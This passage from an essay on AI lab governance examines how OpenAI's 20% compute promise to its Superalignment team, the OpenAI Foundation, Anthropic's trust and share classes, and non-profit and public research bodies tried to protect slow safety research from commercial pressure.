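A company that fears neglecting slow research can promise that research a share of its computing power, or give someone outside management the power to elect the board. Charities and governments can also fund the research so that it doesn't need customers. Companies and governments have tried all of these measures, but they have enforced them in very different ways.

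### OpenAI's 20% promise

Ring-fenced resources are money, staff or computing power that an organisation reserves for one purpose and protects from other demands. The best-known attempt at a leading AI lab began with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, test whether it was safe, and then run it with vast computing power to work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which it would provide "over the next four years".

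The words "to date" fix the amount of computing OpenAI promised. If it had 100 units in July 2023, it promised 20. If its total then grows fourfold to 400 units, which is about how much its capacity grew in 2025 alone, the promise still covers only 20 units, or 5%. OpenAI would have to promise another 60 units to keep the share at a fifth.

"Over the next four years" is harder to interpret. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said its members never learned what the phrase meant. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the computing in the fourth year. The next table compares the first two readings if OpenAI's total computing power doubles every year.

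| Year | Total units | Share if the team gets 20 units every year | Share if it gets 20 units spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem, rather than to the team it called its "chief basic research bet". It expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the promise too.

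The team did badly on any of these readings. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its computing came out of the ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said this got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned. Another said the team had struggled from the start. The sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for more chips, and he never came back to work after Altman's return. The team's supply of chips had apparently depended on one executive's standing, which might also have been true if the company had promised nothing.

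Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

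Leike knew the team's situation first-hand, and the anonymous accounts support him. The accounts don't show where the chips denied to the team went. They could have been used to serve ChatGPT's users or to train the next model. But OpenAI had called controlling superintelligence part of its core problem and had committed a specific amount to it, so the shortfall is unusually well documented.

One argument for having safety researchers work alongside a model's builders is that they can find problems while there is still time to fix them. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop", and they put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. One reason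 is that it is hard to measure how much computing safety research gets once it is merged with other work.

The promise was a public announcement with no reporting dates, and nobody outside OpenAI could have forced the company to keep it. Insiders had a strong reason to keep quiet, because departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that term and that OpenAI was changing it.

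A better promise would cover a share of current computing, require published figures, and give someone outside management the power to release the chips. It would also cost far more. OpenAI spent roughly $17.4 billion on research computing and on running its models in 2025, and a fifth of that would have been about $3.5 billion.

### A foundation above OpenAI

In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI's capped-profit company used its legal power to dismiss Altman. The staff, many of whom held equity, rebelled, and he returned within days. Several of the directors who had removed him left the board.

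In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before they let the change go ahead. The terms published by Delaware's attorney general require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it. The attorneys general can enforce these promises because they can take a charity to court.

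But the conditions are mainly about safety decisions. They let the foundation stop an unsafe product, but they don't reserve any computing for research or prevent managers from stopping a promising experiment. The new structure was already in place when OpenAI researchers complained that they couldn't get computing credits for work outside language models.

The foundation also has close ties to the company it supervises. Most of its directors sat on the company's board, and the conditions required only that at least two of them be off that board within a year. The foundation's wealth also rises and falls with OpenAI's share price. That may help it fund good causes, but it gives the foundation a financial reason to approve a profitable release.

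### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict by giving control to people who can't gain from its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before the company went public in November 2026, sets out five classes of shares.

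| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |

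According to the filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, but its control of that majority is limited. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust chooses three of the seven directors and the other shareholders choose three, with the founders' 50.1% deciding the shareholders' choice. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without consent from the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

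If the trust wants to stop the founders from releasing a model, it can replace its own three directors with people who will vote against the release, but three votes are one short of a majority. If the seventh director supports the founders, the trust needs the committee's permission to replace that director. The founders can protect a seventh director who supports them, but they can't choose one without the trust.

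The trust was in a stronger position before the listing. In early October it could elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), although it had left one of those seats empty since May. With a full board, it would not have needed anyone else's vote or consent.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, and the company must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops complained that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders couldn't check for other limits. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would apparently have a formal way to do so, whereas OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave.

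Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. They would keep that share of the votes even after giving away 80% of their stock, as each has pledged to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. The company's Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million shares, or about 5%, which implies a total of nearly 17 billion. The founders therefore own about 10% of the company between them and would own about 2% after giving away the pledged stock.

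Two percent of a company that expected a $1.5 trillion valuation is $30 billion, or more than $4 billion for each founder. The founders will still have plenty of reason to care about the share price, even though no outsider can dismiss them for letting it fall.

The founders' special share disappears when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. After that, someone who buys up ordinary shares would have to wait for several annual elections to replace all the directors those shares can elect. The trust's own power does not expire.

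### What investors can demand

In practice, a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit and purpose mostly lets its directors consider more than the share price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that objection into account.

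Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its stated public purpose. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, many investors would qualify, but most of them bought the shares to make money. Anthropic's trust holds one share that it can't sell, so it probably wouldn't qualify on its own. Members of the public can't sue, even though the stated purpose is meant to benefit them.

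In the filing, Anthropic warns that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Its language about the mission is more restrained, and much less blunt than OpenAI's 2019 warning to its investors. Anthropic says it must balance investors' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with the responsible development of AI.

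Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic also told investors that its central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That is close to the core problem Anthropic faces as an AI developer, but it gives investors a reason to object if safety work slows the plan. They can't vote the managers out, but they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and less rewarding to work there.

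Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and a modest test came on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also said the company would hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model in capabilities research.

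This went further than Mowshowitz had expected from reading the filing a month earlier, when he thought Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Public shareholders could not have blocked the delay, so the founders' votes protected a decision that was bad for sales, at least in the short run.

Anthropic could afford the delay, however. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and it could keep selling its existing models while it waited. The effect on AI development may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic continues smaller experiments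 during the delay, and its competitors don't have to wait.

The delay also didn't test the trust, because no disagreement between the trustees and the founders has become public. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect the listing itself to test the company's commitment. A harder case would arise if safety required giving up a large product for a year and the founders didn't want to, because the trust would then need the seventh director.

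### Research without customers

Boards and trusts can restrain a company, but it still has to earn money. Another remedy is to remove the need for sales. In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2022) proposed focused research organisations, non-profits that each have a full-time team, one technical goal and roughly $20–100 million to spend over about five years. They are meant for work too large for a university group and not profitable enough for investors.

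The Lean FRO, founded in 2023 with a five-year plan, is an example in software. It develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, so a commercial lab's research drew on work that a non-profit does not sell. Companies benefit from shared tools like this, but each would prefer that someone else pay for them.

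A focused research organisation is demanding because it has a five-year limit and a fixed goal. Aghion and colleagues would describe this as direction, but without a profit motive. Such an organisation suits a problem whose solution is mostly engineering. Someone who thinks general intelligence still needs a new theory would struggle to write the plan and might, like Lenat in his plan for Cyc, set dates that the research could not meet.

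Philanthropic institutes can be more flexible. The Astera Institute has $1 billion for AGI research over ten years, and its staff can change their approach without losing their budget, as long as the donor agrees. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023 with £800 million, funds risky projects and expects many to fail. The law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, though they still decide its later budgets. ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

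Researchers used a small public budget to build BLOOM, a large language model, on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,000 researchers joined the effort, a one-year project called BigScience that began in 2021. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the project, but the project did not have to sell anything. French public bodies gave it computing time worth about €3 million. The team trained BLOOM on 384 chips for about three and a half months, starting in March 2022, and released it free of charge that July. The model had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and worked in 46 human languages.

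BigScience delivered what it had promised, roughly on time, and let anyone study the result. But OpenAI had finished GPT-3 two years earlier, and it released ChatGPT less than five months after BLOOM came out. The French grant paid for one model, while OpenAI had customers and investors to fund more.

The gap in computing has since become very large. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of about $9 billion a year, BLOOM's €3 million would pay for about three hours of research computing, and Astera's average of $100 million a year would pay for about four days. Anthropic has $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), far more than any philanthropic institute has to spend.

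Some people have therefore proposed an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and physicists from many countries use them. An AI version could share the cost of computers in the same way, do research that companies neglect, and share the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2024 that a European one would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is many times CERN's annual budget of well under $2 billion, but about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026 alone.

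Besides finding money, an AI laboratory would have to compete with companies for staff, whereas no company can attract physicists away from CERN by offering a larger collider. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international project for AI safety research and warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models. Those companies might also refuse to give the project access to their models. Governments can divert research too, as SRI found when DARPA's priorities changed after the Shakey robot project.

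A non-commercial body can be useful without matching companies' computing power. It can build shared tools, as the Lean FRO does, or try many ideas at small scale, which Sutskever thinks is cheap. But when one of those ideas works, someone has to pay to test it on thousands of chips, and so far that has usually been a company.

This table includes the remedies from earlier cases. Several lasted for years, but most depended on people who could change their minds.

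| Remedy | What it was meant to secure | Who could enforce it | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-off products (Webmind) | Income for research | Nobody | Took staff time; the company ran out of money |
| Employee ownership (Cycorp) | Independence from investors | Employee shareholders | Lasted decades, but contracts steered about half the work |
| Separate research company (Voss) | Staff free of customers' demands | The founder | Worked for about five years, until he returned to selling |
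| Independent non-profit (Thousand Brains Project) | Staff and open research | Its own leaders | Separate since 2025; depends on donors |
| Terms of sale (DeepMind) | Separate operation and control of AGI | The founders, against Google | About nine years of freedom, but no lasting control |
| Capped profit (OpenAI, 2019) | Profits above a limit for the non-profit | The non-profit board | Abandoned in 2025 |
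| Founder's voting majority (Meta's FAIR) | Freedom from shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | About ten years, until his priorities changed |
| Straight-shot lab (SSI) | No products before the final goal | Its founders and investors | No release in 29 months, and no public results |
| Promised computing (OpenAI, 2023) | 20% of existing computing for alignment | Nobody outside the company | Never delivered, according to six sources |
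| Foundation control (OpenAI, 2025) | Safety decisions based on the mission | The foundation and two attorneys general | In force; reserves no computing for research |
| Trust and founders' share (Anthropic) | A balance between mission and profit | The trustees and founders | Allowed a six-week delay; the trust is untested |
| Focused research organisation (Lean FRO) | One goal for five years | Its donors and board | Produced a tool that companies use |
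| Public computing grant (BLOOM) | Computers for one open model | The public bodies that gave it | Delivered, but with no money for a successor |
| Public agency (ARIA) | Risky research, with ten years' protection from closure | Parliament | Still within its first ten years |
| International laboratory | Shared computers and open results | Member governments | A proposal |
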